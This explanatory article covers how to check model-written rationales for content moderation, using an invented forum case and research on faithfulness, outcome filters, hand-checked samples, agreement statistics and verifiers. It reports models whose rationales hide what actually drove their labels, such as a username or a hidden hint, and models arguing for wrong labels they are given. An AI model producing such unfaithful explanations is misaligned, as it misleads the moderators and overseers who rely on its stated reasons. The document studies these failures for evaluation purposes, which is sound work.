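# Checking model-written rationales: hand-checked samples, agreement tests and verifier models

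## What a model-written rationale is and what can be wrong with it

A model-written rationale is an explanation that a language model writes alongside a label or an answer. Developers ask for rationales when they use a model to sort text in bulk, because a label alone gives a person nothing to check. The rationale may be a separate short text or the model's reasoning trace (or chain of thought), which is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. Either way, the rationale is more output from the same model, and it can be wrong in several largely unrelated ways.

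Take an invented case. A gardening forum has a model label 20,000 comments against its harassment policy and write a rationale of about 60 words for each. The policy forbids belittling a member in place of a reply, and it forbids telling a member to leave. One comment, posted under the username troll_king88, reads:

> Dana, ten paragraphs and still no point. Leave this forum to people who can think.

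The model labels it "harassment" and writes:

> The comment addresses another member, Dana, by name. It mocks the length of her post without answering anything in it. It then implies that she cannot think, which belittles her, and tells her to leave the forum. The policy forbids belittling a member in place of a reply and forbids telling a member to leave, so this is harassment.

A moderator would accept that rationale. In the invented case, 12% of the rationales, or 2,400, contain an error or fail to justify their label, and this one does neither. But suppose a developer resubmits the same words under the username rosebed_jo, and the model labels them acceptable. The developer then submits "Lovely roses, Dana" under troll_king88, and the model labels it harassment. The label therefore depended on the username and not on the insult, but the rationale mentions only the insult.

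Real systems come close to this. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) estimated that roughly 10–40% of "toxic" labels could flip when a name replaced a pronoun. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found loan decisions that depended on a sentence about religion that the model's reasoning seldom cited.

### What people use rationales for

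Whether the hidden username matters depends on how the forum will use the rationale. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys how platforms use language models in moderation, where model-written explanations appear in training data, human review and appeals.

In training, a developer uses one model's labels and rationales (the teacher's) to train another model (the student). The student learns from the rationale's text, so that text has to be true and has to justify the label. The teacher's internal process matters less, though the student may still pick up a bias from the labels. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meguellati in which models often cleaned up toxic expressions when explaining why a comment was toxic, and so left out cues that the student needed, even though every sentence in such an explanation could be accurate.

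*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate, not as a report of how the model reached its conclusion. By that standard the rationale about Dana is adequate, because the moderator can check it against the comment and the policy, and it is consistent with both. The paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with the first proposal. The two are compatible if the need for faithfulness depends on what the reviewer is doing. The model's real reasons matter to a moderator who uses the rationale to judge how far to trust the model's labels, but not to one who decides the case afresh from the comment.

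Convincing prose in a rationale is a hazard as much as a merit, because it can sway both human and model raters. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings and 13,600 model ratings of how plausible 200 question-and-answer pairs were. It reports that both sets of ratings shifted when the pair came with a model-written rationale for or against the answer, even though these were commonsense questions on which people hardly need help.

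A rationale used to document a decision has to be more than true and relevant. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, requires a forum that removes a comment to send its author a statement of reasons. The statement has to explain why the comment breaches the forum's terms, which a true and relevant rationale can do, but it also has to give "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision". If the model's label alone led to the removal, the rationale about Dana would give troll_king88 a reason that the system never relied on.

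### Sound, supportive, faithful, plausible

A rationale is *sound* when its statements are true to the input and its steps follow. It is *supportive* when accepting it would justify the label. It is *faithful* when it reflects what led the model to the label. It is *plausible* when it convinces a reader, whether or not it is sound or faithful. It is *defective* when it is unsound or does not support its label.

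A measure of supportiveness has to guard against rationales that only restate the label. *RORA* (2024), a method for scoring free-text rationales, is motivated by how these bad rationales can score very well on informativeness. For example, "This is harassment because it harasses Dana" lets anyone predict the label but gives no reason for it.

The clear separation of faithfulness from plausibility goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

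Four short variants of the rationale for the comment to Dana show that a rationale can have some of these properties without the others. In every row, the model chose the label because of the username.

| Variant | Sound | Supportive | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The comment implies that Dana cannot think and tells her to leave. The policy forbids both." | yes | yes | yes | no |
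| "This is the author's fifth message telling Dana to leave, which the policy forbids." | no: the model saw one comment and no history | yes | yes | no |
| "The comment addresses Dana by name and mentions the length of her post." | yes | no | to a hasty reader | no |
| "The author's username is troll_king88, so the comment is harassment." | no: the conclusion does not follow | no: the policy is about comments, not names | no | yes |

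The first variant is not defective, so it is not among the 2,400. If a forum found and deleted every defective rationale, it would keep 17,600 and not know how many of those hide the influence of a username. It would also delete the last variant, the only one of the four that could have shown a moderator that usernames were deciding cases.

That last variant is faithful but wrong, a combination that most writers on the subject allow. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) treat validity (whether the steps are correct) and faithfulness (whether the model relied on them) as distinct targets. The annotator instructions for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of human-labelled reasoning traces, count a trace as faithful even if some steps contain factual or logical errors. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021),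 from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction between the accuracy of an explanation and the accuracy of the decision. However, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) calls a trace faithful only if it is also procedurally correct, so the troll_king88 rationale would fail that definition but meet the definition given above.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found this combination in practice. They extracted the passages that drove a classifier's predictions about human-rights cases. The passages scored well on faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give. They also asked their expert separately whether the passages support the outcome and whether they suffice to deduce it. "Supportive", as defined above, is closer to the second, stricter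 question.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to tests that mark a trace unfaithful whenever it omits something that influenced the answer. Any short text compresses a computation spread across a large network, so an omission may only mean that the account is incomplete. This is a good objection, and it is why the invented developer ran two tests on the username. If the model had labelled "Lovely roses, Dana" acceptable under troll_king88, the insult would have had some influence on the label, and the rationale would have been incomplete. The model did not, so the reason given in the rationale had no effect.

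A useful rationale has to include the factors that mattered and leave out those that did not. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model could copy its whole input as the explanation. That explanation would never omit an influential factor, but it would be neither faithful nor informative.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a practical criterion by treating an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people predict the model's answers to similar cases. Someone who had read the rationale about the insult would wrongly expect the same label under rosebed_jo. Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to be out of reach and asked for a graded measure, which this criterion allows because predictions can improve by different amounts.

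### Why reading does not settle faithfulness

Two models could give the comment to Dana the same label and write the same 59-word rationale, even though one responded to the insult and the other to the username. Only one of the rationales would be faithful. Even a careful checker who has the comment, the label and the rationale could not tell which, because none of these shows how the model produced the label.

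In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave a small Llama model a multiple-choice maths problem, and it answered E. When they added a hint towards B, the correct option, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. They judged this derivation indistinguishable from genuine reasoning.

Comparing the rationale with a person's own explanation does not help either. A label can have several good justifications, as Siegel and colleagues note, and a model may have used none of them. A single reference answer is also a poor fit for abuse because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues observe, annotators of hate speech give different labels and reasons depending on their backgrounds and values. Asking the model again only produces more text. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that models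 gave uninformative answers when researchers asked why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness. They also exclude measures of how well people work with the explanations, and use a hypothetical system to show why. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with it because the sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system decides.

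Readers can sometimes spot an unfaithful trace, but they cannot confirm that a trace is faithful just by reading it. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. The correct value, 13, must have come from outside the written steps. When a trace has no visible inconsistency, as is usually the case, researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and that their results can differ across tasks and models.

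### Counting a check's mistakes

Any check on rationales makes two kinds of mistake: passing a defective rationale (a *false acceptance*) and discarding a good one (a *false rejection*). Suppose 12 of 100 forum rationales are defective and 88 are good, and a check discards 9 of the defective ones and 8 of the good ones. Its false acceptance rate is 3 in 12, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 8 in 88, or about 9%. Of the 83 rationales the forum keeps, 3 are defective, or 3.6%. This share depends on how many rationales were defective to begin with. Over all 20,000 comments, the same check would pass 600 defective rationales and discard 1,600 good ones.

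Many checks return a score instead of a verdict, and the developer picks the cut-off. Suppose a check gives two defective rationales suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Discarding everything above 0.7 causes one false acceptance and no false rejections. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 causes one false rejection and no false acceptances. To evaluate the scores without choosing a cut-off, researchers use *AUROC*, the chance that a random defective rationale scores higher than a random good one. Here the defective rationale scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

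An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rate faithful traces as more suspect than unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues compared several detectors of unfaithful traces with the human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*. A prompted model acting as judge scored 0.782. A standard measure, which deletes steps from the trace and checks whether the answer's probability changes, scored 0.349. Knowing only whether the model's answer was wrong gave 0.696, because 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers. A detector can therefore get a fairly high AUROC by detecting something correlated with unfaithfulness rather than unfaithfulness itself. The labels may also be unreliable, because the benchmark tells annotators to judge each trace after reading the question, the trace and the answer, a procedure that Jacovi and Goldberg rule out.

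### Five checks and the properties they test

A *golden set* is a small sample whose labels and rationales people have checked by hand, used to measure everything else. In a *rewording* test, the developer gives the model the same comment with a differently phrased prompt and checks whether the label and rationale change. An *agreement* test compares several rationales that one model writes for the same comment. A *verifier* is a model that judges the rationale, and is often smaller than the one that wrote it. An *intervention* test changes something that might have driven the label, such as the username, or edits the reasoning itself, and checks whether the label changes. None of the five is meant to measure plausibility, but plausibility can affect any check that relies on a reader's judgement.

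| Check | Sound | Supportive | Faithful | Where plausibility gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden set | yes, against the comment | yes, against the policy | no | a persuasive text can win over the person checking |
| Rewording | indirectly: instability is a warning | indirectly | at most a hint, if the label changes and the reasons do not | little, unless a reader judges the differences |
| Agreement | indirectly: misses an error that every sample repeats | indirectly | no | a convincing mistake can recur in every sample |
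| Verifier | yes, as far as the verifier can judge | yes, with the same limit | no | a persuasive text can sway a model too |
| Intervention | no | no | yes, through a proxy | little, when the test looks only at labels |

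## How rationales are produced, and the first screening

A developer can have a model write the reasons before or after the label, supply the correct label and ask only for the reasons, or train a small model to imitate reasons that a larger one wrote. Any of these methods could produce the same 59 words about the comment to Dana, but they tend to produce different defects, and the simple rules that developers apply first catch only some of those defects.

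### Four production routes

When the reasons come first, they can influence the label. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so the choice between "harassment" and "acceptable" can depend on the rationale. It may not, however, since a username can tip the model towards "harassment" before it writes anything. An early mistake in the reasoning can also carry through to the label. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that a 7-billion-parameter model got right when it gave only a label and wrong when it reasoned first. The reasoning was complete and consistent, but it rested on a misreading of the text.

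When the model writes the label first, the rationale cannot have influenced it. The rationale may still name the right factors if whatever produced the label also shapes the explanation. But if the label is wrong, the model continues from it, and the most likely continuation is an argument for it. For example, a model that has just labelled "Lovely roses, Dana" as harassment will tend to say that the compliment is sarcastic.

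Developers supply the label when they already have a trusted one and need only the explanation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, did this for a system that compares generated images, because even strong models often disagree with people about which image is better (about 30% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro). An early version of the practice comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, a method by which a model learns from its own rationales:

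1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. The developer keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asks again. Zelikman and colleagues called this step *rationalization*.
4. The developer keeps the new rationales that reach the correct answer and removes the hint from the training copy.
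5. The developer trains the original model on both groups and repeats the process until performance levels off.

After step 4, nothing in the dataset marks which rationales the model wrote with the answer in view.

A model that sees the answer in advance may argue towards whatever label it receives. In *JPO* (2026), a project on predicting criminal judgments, the teacher saw both the case and the court's decision, and at first wrote explanations that started from the outcome. A prompt that made it reason from the case to the decision worked better. *Context-CoT* (2026) avoids the problem by hiding the correct answer from the teacher and having a separate model check the teacher's result against it. But the developer then gets no usable rationale for items that the teacher keeps getting wrong, which are often the items where one would be most useful.

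The evidence is mixed on whether giving a model the correct label improves its rationales. Shi and colleagues had two people score rationales from different prompts, and adding the correct label raised the scores considerably. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four newer models the correct answer and scored their reasoning automatically. Scores rose for all four models on one dataset but showed no consistent change on two others. The scoring probably explains part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues' raters marked a rationale down if it did not fit the correct label, so a model given the label had an advantage regardless of how well it explained its answer.

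In the remaining route, a student model learns to write rationales by imitating a teacher's. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a moderation model for images, is one such student. Gemini 2 Flash labelled its training images by splitting each decision into smaller questions, and a separate language model then simplified Gemini's detailed reasoning into rationales. ShieldGemma 2 learned to output a label and a rationale on half of its training data, and only a label on the other half. In use, it computes its safety score from the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". Because a student like this imitates a simplified version of another model's reasoning, its rationales can repeat the teacher's mistakes and add new ones from the simplification. The student's own label may also depend on something entirely different from the reasons in its rationale.

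### Rules that need no judgement

Some defects are visible without understanding the rationale, and a short program can filter them out. Shi and colleagues applied three filtering rules, in order, to a collection of rationales for Chinese language tasks. They removed texts that the model had flagged as unanswerable for safety reasons, then rationales that exceeded 1,024 tokens when combined with their labels, and then rationales whose final judgement contradicted the label. The final collection contained 252,507 rationales.

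Format problems can be common. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether an image makes its message persuasive. When they asked models trained only on labels to give reasons too, one failed to write a rationale in 13.4% of cases and another in 86.4%. Under a harassment policy, a model probably refuses most often when a comment is very abusive, so a forum that silently drops refusals may lose its clearest cases of harassment. The forum should count what each rule discards, separately for each label.

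The rule about the final judgement catches rationales that contradict their own label. In one example from Lee, Kim and colleagues, an image warned against putting flammable items near a gas stove. The model argued that the image was persuasive and then answered that it was not. That answer was correct. In the setting Lee, Kim and colleagues examined, 17 of the 21 such rationales had a correct label. However, the rule works only if the last sentence sums up the argument. If a rationale argues for "acceptable" in three sentences and ends "so this is harassment", the rule passes it.

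Shi and colleagues then searched the rationales for phrases such as "supports the given label", which suggest that the model had known the label in advance. Annotators deleted or rewrote the sentences containing them in about 50 of the 10,000 rationales (0.5%). The model had seen the label for all 10,000, so this figure measures how often the wording revealed that, not how often the model reasoned backward from the label. The edits made those 50 rationales look more independent of the label without changing how they were produced.

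Their own experiment with a wrong label shows that a keyword search can miss a bad rationale. They gave the model two questions, "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?", and told it that the two did not match. The model first noted that both asked for the same thing. It then suggested that some broader context might call for more precise wording, and concluded that the questions did not fully match. This rationale would pass every rule above, because it contains none of the listed phrases and its last sentence agrees with the label the model received.

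A developer can even suppress the telltale phrases by accident. In a later step, Wang and colleagues gave the teacher an earlier comparison as a hint for scoring a single image. They told it to "act as if you assess by your own judgement" and never to mention the hint. A keyword search of the results would find little, even if the teacher had relied heavily on the hint.

The position of the answer in a trace is a somewhat better clue to whether the model had seen it beforehand. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had one model write reasoning traces for 935 maths problems under two conditions. The model saw only the problem in one condition, and in the other it also saw the answer and was asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept only traces with correct answers. The answer appeared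 in the first fifth of the trace in 47.4% of cases when the model had seen it, and in 26.6% when it had not. Rejecting traces with such early answers would be a poor screening rule, because it would miss more than half of the traces written with the answer in view and discard over a quarter of the others. The measure is more useful for comparing teachers or prompts. Asking the model to derive the answer before stating it lowered the 47.4% to 36.0%, and across eight models the effect of showing the answer ranged from nothing to a rise of nearly 27 points.

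This clue may not work for the forum. A maths answer is a specific number that should appear late, while "harassment" is the subject of the policy and could reasonably appear in the first line of any rationale. Lee, Lee and colleagues also found that traces of this kind harmed student models on maths and code but not on multiple-choice tests, where the model picks an option and derives little.

### The outcome filter

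An *outcome filter* keeps a rationale only if its final label matches the known correct one. It is step 2 of STaR, and Zelikman and colleagues stated its underlying assumption that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that lead to wrong ones. This is plausible on average, and the filter takes almost no work once the correct labels exist. The forum could apply it only to comments that its moderators have already decided.

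The filter is weak when a model can easily guess the right answer. If the reasoning is worthless and the model guesses, one rationale in five passes when there are five options, and half pass when there are two. Zelikman and colleagues noted that yes-or-no decisions yield many poor rationales for this reason, and a harassment label is a yes-or-no decision. If the developer has supplied the label, the filter screens out even less, because it mostly checks that the model copied the label.

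Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured how often correct answers came with valid rationales on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, gave the right answer in 59% of its solutions. A model that knew 18% of the answers and guessed the rest would score the same. GPT-4, which was given the relevant facts for each question, judged only 19% of the correct solutions to have a valid rationale. An outcome filter would therefore have kept 59 of every 100 solutions, including about 11 whose rationales GPT-4 judged valid. GPT-4's verdicts were imperfect. On 100 rationales, their agreement with the researchers' own verdicts had a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

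A newer paper, *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), also found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. It used 10,734 traces from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on maths, commonsense science and questions that combine several documents. In one illustration, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2, and writes 12. The answer is correct, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16.

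Advani's rate depends on a cut-off. Three judge models scored each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and a trace counted as flawed if its average score fell below 0.8. One wrong step is therefore enough to make a four-step trace count as flawed, but not a five-step one. This scoring makes the rate hard to compare with the StrategyQA result, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate for a current large model.

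Larger models have shown the same gap on much harder problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 olympiad problems. When the final answer was right, the full solution was correct 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini and never for three other models. Newer models have replaced all five, and an olympiad solution has far more places to go wrong than a 60-word rationale about a forum comment. But whatever the model's age, the filter checks only the label, so it cannot separate good reasons from bad ones that lead to the same label.

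An outcome filter can also discard good rationales, especially where people disagree about the labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues called a rationale valid if it described the image accurately and supported the label the model gave. In four models they trained on rationales, 72–83% of the rationales with correct labels were valid, as were 74–81% of those with wrong labels. An outcome filter would usefully have removed the wrong labels, but it would have barely changed the share of valid rationales for three of the four models.

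### Rationales with and without the label

Lee, Kim and colleagues had given their teachers the correct label, so they tested whether this had distorted the rationales. They had four teachers write rationales with and without the label, then compared each pair using embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and comparing two lists gives an estimate of how similar the texts are in meaning. The average similarity was 91.6%. They took this as a sign that the label may have had little influence on a rationale's content when the teacher could find the label unaided.

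The comparison covered only cases in which the teacher chose the correct label by itself, so both rationales defended the same decision. It left out cases in which the teacher would otherwise have argued for the opposite decision, and those are where a supplied label would change the argument most.

The 91.6% also needs a baseline, because any two rationales about the same image and message share most of their subject matter. A useful baseline would be the score for two rationales that argue for opposite labels. In the same experiment, overlap in word sequences was only 40.3%. A second measure of meaning gave 91.8%, but this fell to 51.4% after a rescaling that subtracts the similarity expected of unrelated sentences.

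Even a perfect match would not show what caused a rationale, as with the two models that wrote identical rationales about Dana. A teacher could produce the same text by analyzing the image or by using the label and the arguments that usually go with it.

Lee, Kim and colleagues therefore also edited the image to weaken the visual evidence that a rationale cited, and checked whether the teacher's confidence in its label fell. Confidence fell in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% for irrelevant edits. This is better evidence than similarity, because it links the cited features to the teacher's decisions. It still does not show that the rationale came from those features rather than from the supplied label, and Lee, Kim and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out justification after the fact.

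A more direct test is to supply a wrong label. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaces the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one and counts how often the teacher gives it. A teacher that never sees the wrong answer will still sometimes give it by chance. If it is right 80% of the time on questions with five options, it should do so in about 5% of cases (the 20% of errors, divided among four wrong options). Teachers that were shown the wrong answer gave it about four to five times as often as a teacher whose prompt had no place for an answer. The forum could run the same test by telling its model that "Lovely roses, Dana" is harassment and checking whether the model argues that it is.

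### Testing whether the rationale is enough

Wang and colleagues screened their label-supplied rationales with a stricter test than an outcome filter. The teacher model saw two images and the human preference between them, and wrote a rationale. The same model then received the rationale without the preference and had to predict which image people preferred. The developers discarded the rationale if the prediction was wrong. About 72% passed, which reduced roughly 80,000 comparisons to 57,600.

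The paper describes three kinds of rejected rationale. Some described things that were not in the images, such as a sunset, and so favoured the wrong image. Others ignored the supplied preference and argued for the other image. The rest were too vague to favour either, for example by calling both images reasonable. This test also catches vague rationales, which can easily pass an outcome filter.

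The screening mostly measures supportiveness, and its prompt makes it a lenient test even of that. The prompt contains the user's instruction and the whole rationale, including its scores and summary, and the rationale format names a winner for each aspect. The model can therefore often find the verdict without weighing any reasons. The prompt also includes no images, so an invented sunset would pass if the rationale credited it to the preferred image. For these reasons, the 28% failure rate doesn't estimate how many rationales were defective.

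The four short variants of the rationale about Dana from the previous section all accompany the correct label, so an outcome filter keeps all four. The recovery test would probably reject only the one that merely mentions Dana's name and the length of her post. It would pass the invented claim that this is the author's fifth such message, because that claim, if true, would justify the label. It would also pass "The author's username is troll_king88, so the comment is harassment", because that sentence states the label.

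The forum could fix the last problem by deleting the label and any concluding sentence before the test. The invented fifth message is harder to deal with. If the model sees only the rationale, it has nothing to check the claim against. If it also sees the comment, it can label the comment without using the rationale, so a correct answer no longer shows that the reasons were sufficient. The forum therefore has to check the rationale's statements against the comment separately.

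## Building and using a hand-checked reference set

A person can check a rationale's statements against the comment, but at three minutes each, the forum's 20,000 rationales would take 1,000 hours. Checking a few hundred is practical. The forum can use this golden set to estimate how many of its rationales are defective and to evaluate any automatic check that it runs on the rest.

### What to judge

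The forum first has to decide whether people will judge whole rationales or single statements, because the choice changes the measured error rate. If every rationale makes four statements and each defective rationale contains exactly one false statement, a 12% error rate for rationales is a 3% error rate for statements. Judging single statements shows where the errors are, but not whether the rationale justifies the label, which depends on all the statements together. The 1,600 statements in 400 such rationales are also not independent observations, since a model that misreads a comment will often get several statements about it wrong.

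For a 60-word rationale, the simplest solution is to judge it as a whole and mark where it goes wrong. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, annotators similarly gave each trace one verdict and, if it was unfaithful, named the steps most responsible.

The rubric should ask three separate questions:

1. Is the label correct under the policy?
2. Are the rationale's statements true to the comment and the policy, and do its steps follow?
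3. Would those statements, if true, justify the label?

Suppose a member writes, "He told me to 'leave this forum'. Can a moderator help?" The model labels this harassment and writes, "The comment contains the words 'leave this forum'." That statement is true, but the policy forbids telling a member to leave, not reporting that someone did. The rationale passes question 2 and fails questions 1 and 3. A single overall score wouldn't show which questions it failed, and people who give overall scores tend to mark a rationale down when they disagree with its label.

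*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions for models that grade reasoning about charts. The grader has to ignore fluency, confidence and whether the final answer is correct. A number with no identifiable source in the chart scores low even if it happens to be right. The same instructions would suit human graders just as well.

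Moderators should label each comment themselves before they read the model-written rationale, because the rationale can shift their opinion.

### Which rationales to check

Most of the golden set should be a random sample of the rationales the forum intends to use. If moderators pick rationales that look interesting or that members have appealed, they learn little about the others.

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose the model labelled 1,000 of the 20,000 comments harassment and the rest acceptable. A random sample of 400 would include about 20 harassment rationales. If 5 of those 20 are defective, the true rate for that class could be from about 11% to 47%. The forum needs a more precise estimate because it would send these rationales to people whose comments it removes. It can draw another 200 at random from the harassment rationales alone. If 50 of those are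 defective, the two samples together have 55 defective rationales out of 220, or 25%, with a range of about 20% to 31%.

The extra 200 rationales would distort the overall defect rate if the forum pooled them with the random sample. Suppose the other 380 rationales in the random sample, all for "acceptable" labels, include 43 defective ones. Pooling gives 98 defective in 600, or 16%. Weighting each class by its real share of the comments gives 5% × 25% + 95% × 11.3%, or 12%. The forum can treat other difficult groups, such as sarcastic comments or comments that quote an insult, the same way if it knows how large each group is.

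Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a finer version that Pinterest uses to estimate the daily share of views that went to content that breaks a policy. An item's chance of entering the sample rises with its views and with a risk score from another model, and a small constant keeps every chance above zero. The estimate divides by these chances, so the over-sampling does not bias it. With the same labelling budget, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times higher than when Pinterest sampled by views alone.

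Weighting too strongly by risk can make estimates less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power in a simulation, the confidence interval became 2.9 times wider than with the plain score. A few items that had been very unlikely to be sampled carried very large weights and dominated each estimate.

### Two judges and their disagreements

At least two people should judge each rationale without seeing each other's answers, and a third helps. Dobi and colleagues compared trained reviewers with expert labels in two policy areas. A majority vote of three reviewers caught about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and flagged fewer acceptable items.

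The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when most rationales are good. Suppose two moderators judge the 400 rationales, each marks 48 as defective, and 36 of those are the same. They disagree about 24 rationales and agree about 376, or 94%. But two people who each marked 48 at random would agree about 79% of the time, mostly because both would approve most rationales. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement:

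kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 (both say defective) plus 0.88 × 0.88 (both say good), or 0.789. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.72.

The 24 disputes matter a good deal, even though many researchers would accept a kappa of 0.72. The forum's defect rate would be 9% if it decided that all 24 rationales were good, and 15% if it decided that all were defective.

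Moderators can settle disputes by discussion or by asking a third person, but the forum should keep the original verdicts. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, two annotators labelled every trace alone, discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, cross-checked each other's labels, and discarded whatever they could not settle. The reported kappas, 0.81 to 0.97, measure agreement after this process. Someone who wants to reuse the instructions needs the kappa for the original verdicts, before any discussion, to see whether the instructions alone lead two people to the same verdict.

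Discarding the unsettled cases also makes a golden set easier than the material it represents, so the forum should keep them and mark them as disputed. They may also expose a gap in the policy. Pinterest's experts review violations that keep appearing in the daily samples, and sometimes find that the policy is ambiguous. If the forum's moderators keep disagreeing about whether sarcasm counts as belittling, adding a sentence to the policy will help more than further discussion of single comments.

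### An audit that rejected almost nothing

Sinha and colleagues gave a large model questions with their correct answers and had it write reasoning traces for training small models. Automatic rules removed 358 of the 15,000 traces because they were too short, too long or did not end in the correct answer. Three doctoral-level researchers then checked a random 1,000 traces. Each rejected fewer than six, and Sinha and colleagues report 100% agreement among the three.

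The sample is large enough that five rejections in 1,000 would put the true rejection rate between about 0.2% and 1.2%. It is less clear how wrong a trace had to be before anyone rejected it. The paper lists three grounds for discarding a trace: a malformed data table, a category or series that is not in the chart's real data, and fewer than three steps of reasoning. A trace could include a misread value from a real series, end with the supplied answer, and break none of these rules. Such misreadings are easy to miss. In one example, a small model trained on these traces read 14% from a line at 21%, and its later "verification" steps confirmed the wrong value.

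High agreement is also weak evidence when people reject almost nothing. If each of the three researchers had rejected a different five traces, any two of them would have agreed on 99% of the traces, but with a kappa of about zero. Perfect agreement rules that out, but all three could have been applying the same lenient standard.

The forum can test its moderators by mixing in rationales that it has deliberately spoiled, for instance by adding that this is the author's fifth message to Dana. The moderators' approval is good evidence that a rationale is sound if they approve 99% of the ordinary rationales and catch 19 of 20 spoiled ones, but not if they pass half of the spoiled ones.

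### How many rationales are enough

Suppose the forum's moderators settle their disputes and find 48 defective rationales in the random sample of 400. The estimate is 12%, but another sample of 400 would have given a somewhat different figure. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to express this uncertainty, and it still works when counts are small or rates are close to zero. For an observed rate p in a sample of n, its two ends are

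(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A method with this confidence level produces a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time. For 48 in 400, the range is about 9.2% to 15.6%, or roughly 1,800 to 3,100 defective rationales among the 20,000. Halving the width would take about four times as many hand-checked rationales.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Disagreements between the two moderators could alone have moved the result from 9% to 15%, so a larger sample would not be worth the extra work if they still disagreed that often.

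Measuring a verifier takes a larger set than measuring the defect rate, because only the defective rationales count towards the share of defects it catches. If a verifier catches 38 of the 48, its catch rate is 79%, but the true rate could be from about 66% to 88%. Over all 20,000 comments, it might therefore miss between 280 and 820 defective rationales. To estimate the catch rate to within 5 percentage points, the forum would need about 250 defective rationales, which means checking about 2,000 in total.

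Finding no defects in a sample does not show that the full set has none. If 1% of rationales were defective, a random sample of 300 would still contain no defects about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a defect rate of about 1%, or 200 of the forum's rationales. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of n is compatible with a defect rate of up to about 3/n.

### Correcting an automatic checker's flag rate

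Suppose the forum runs an automatic checker on all 20,000 rationales and it flags 18.4% of them. That is not the defect rate, because the checker misses some defective rationales and flags some good ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of defective rationales that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good ones that it passes. If the forum knows both, it can work backwards:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

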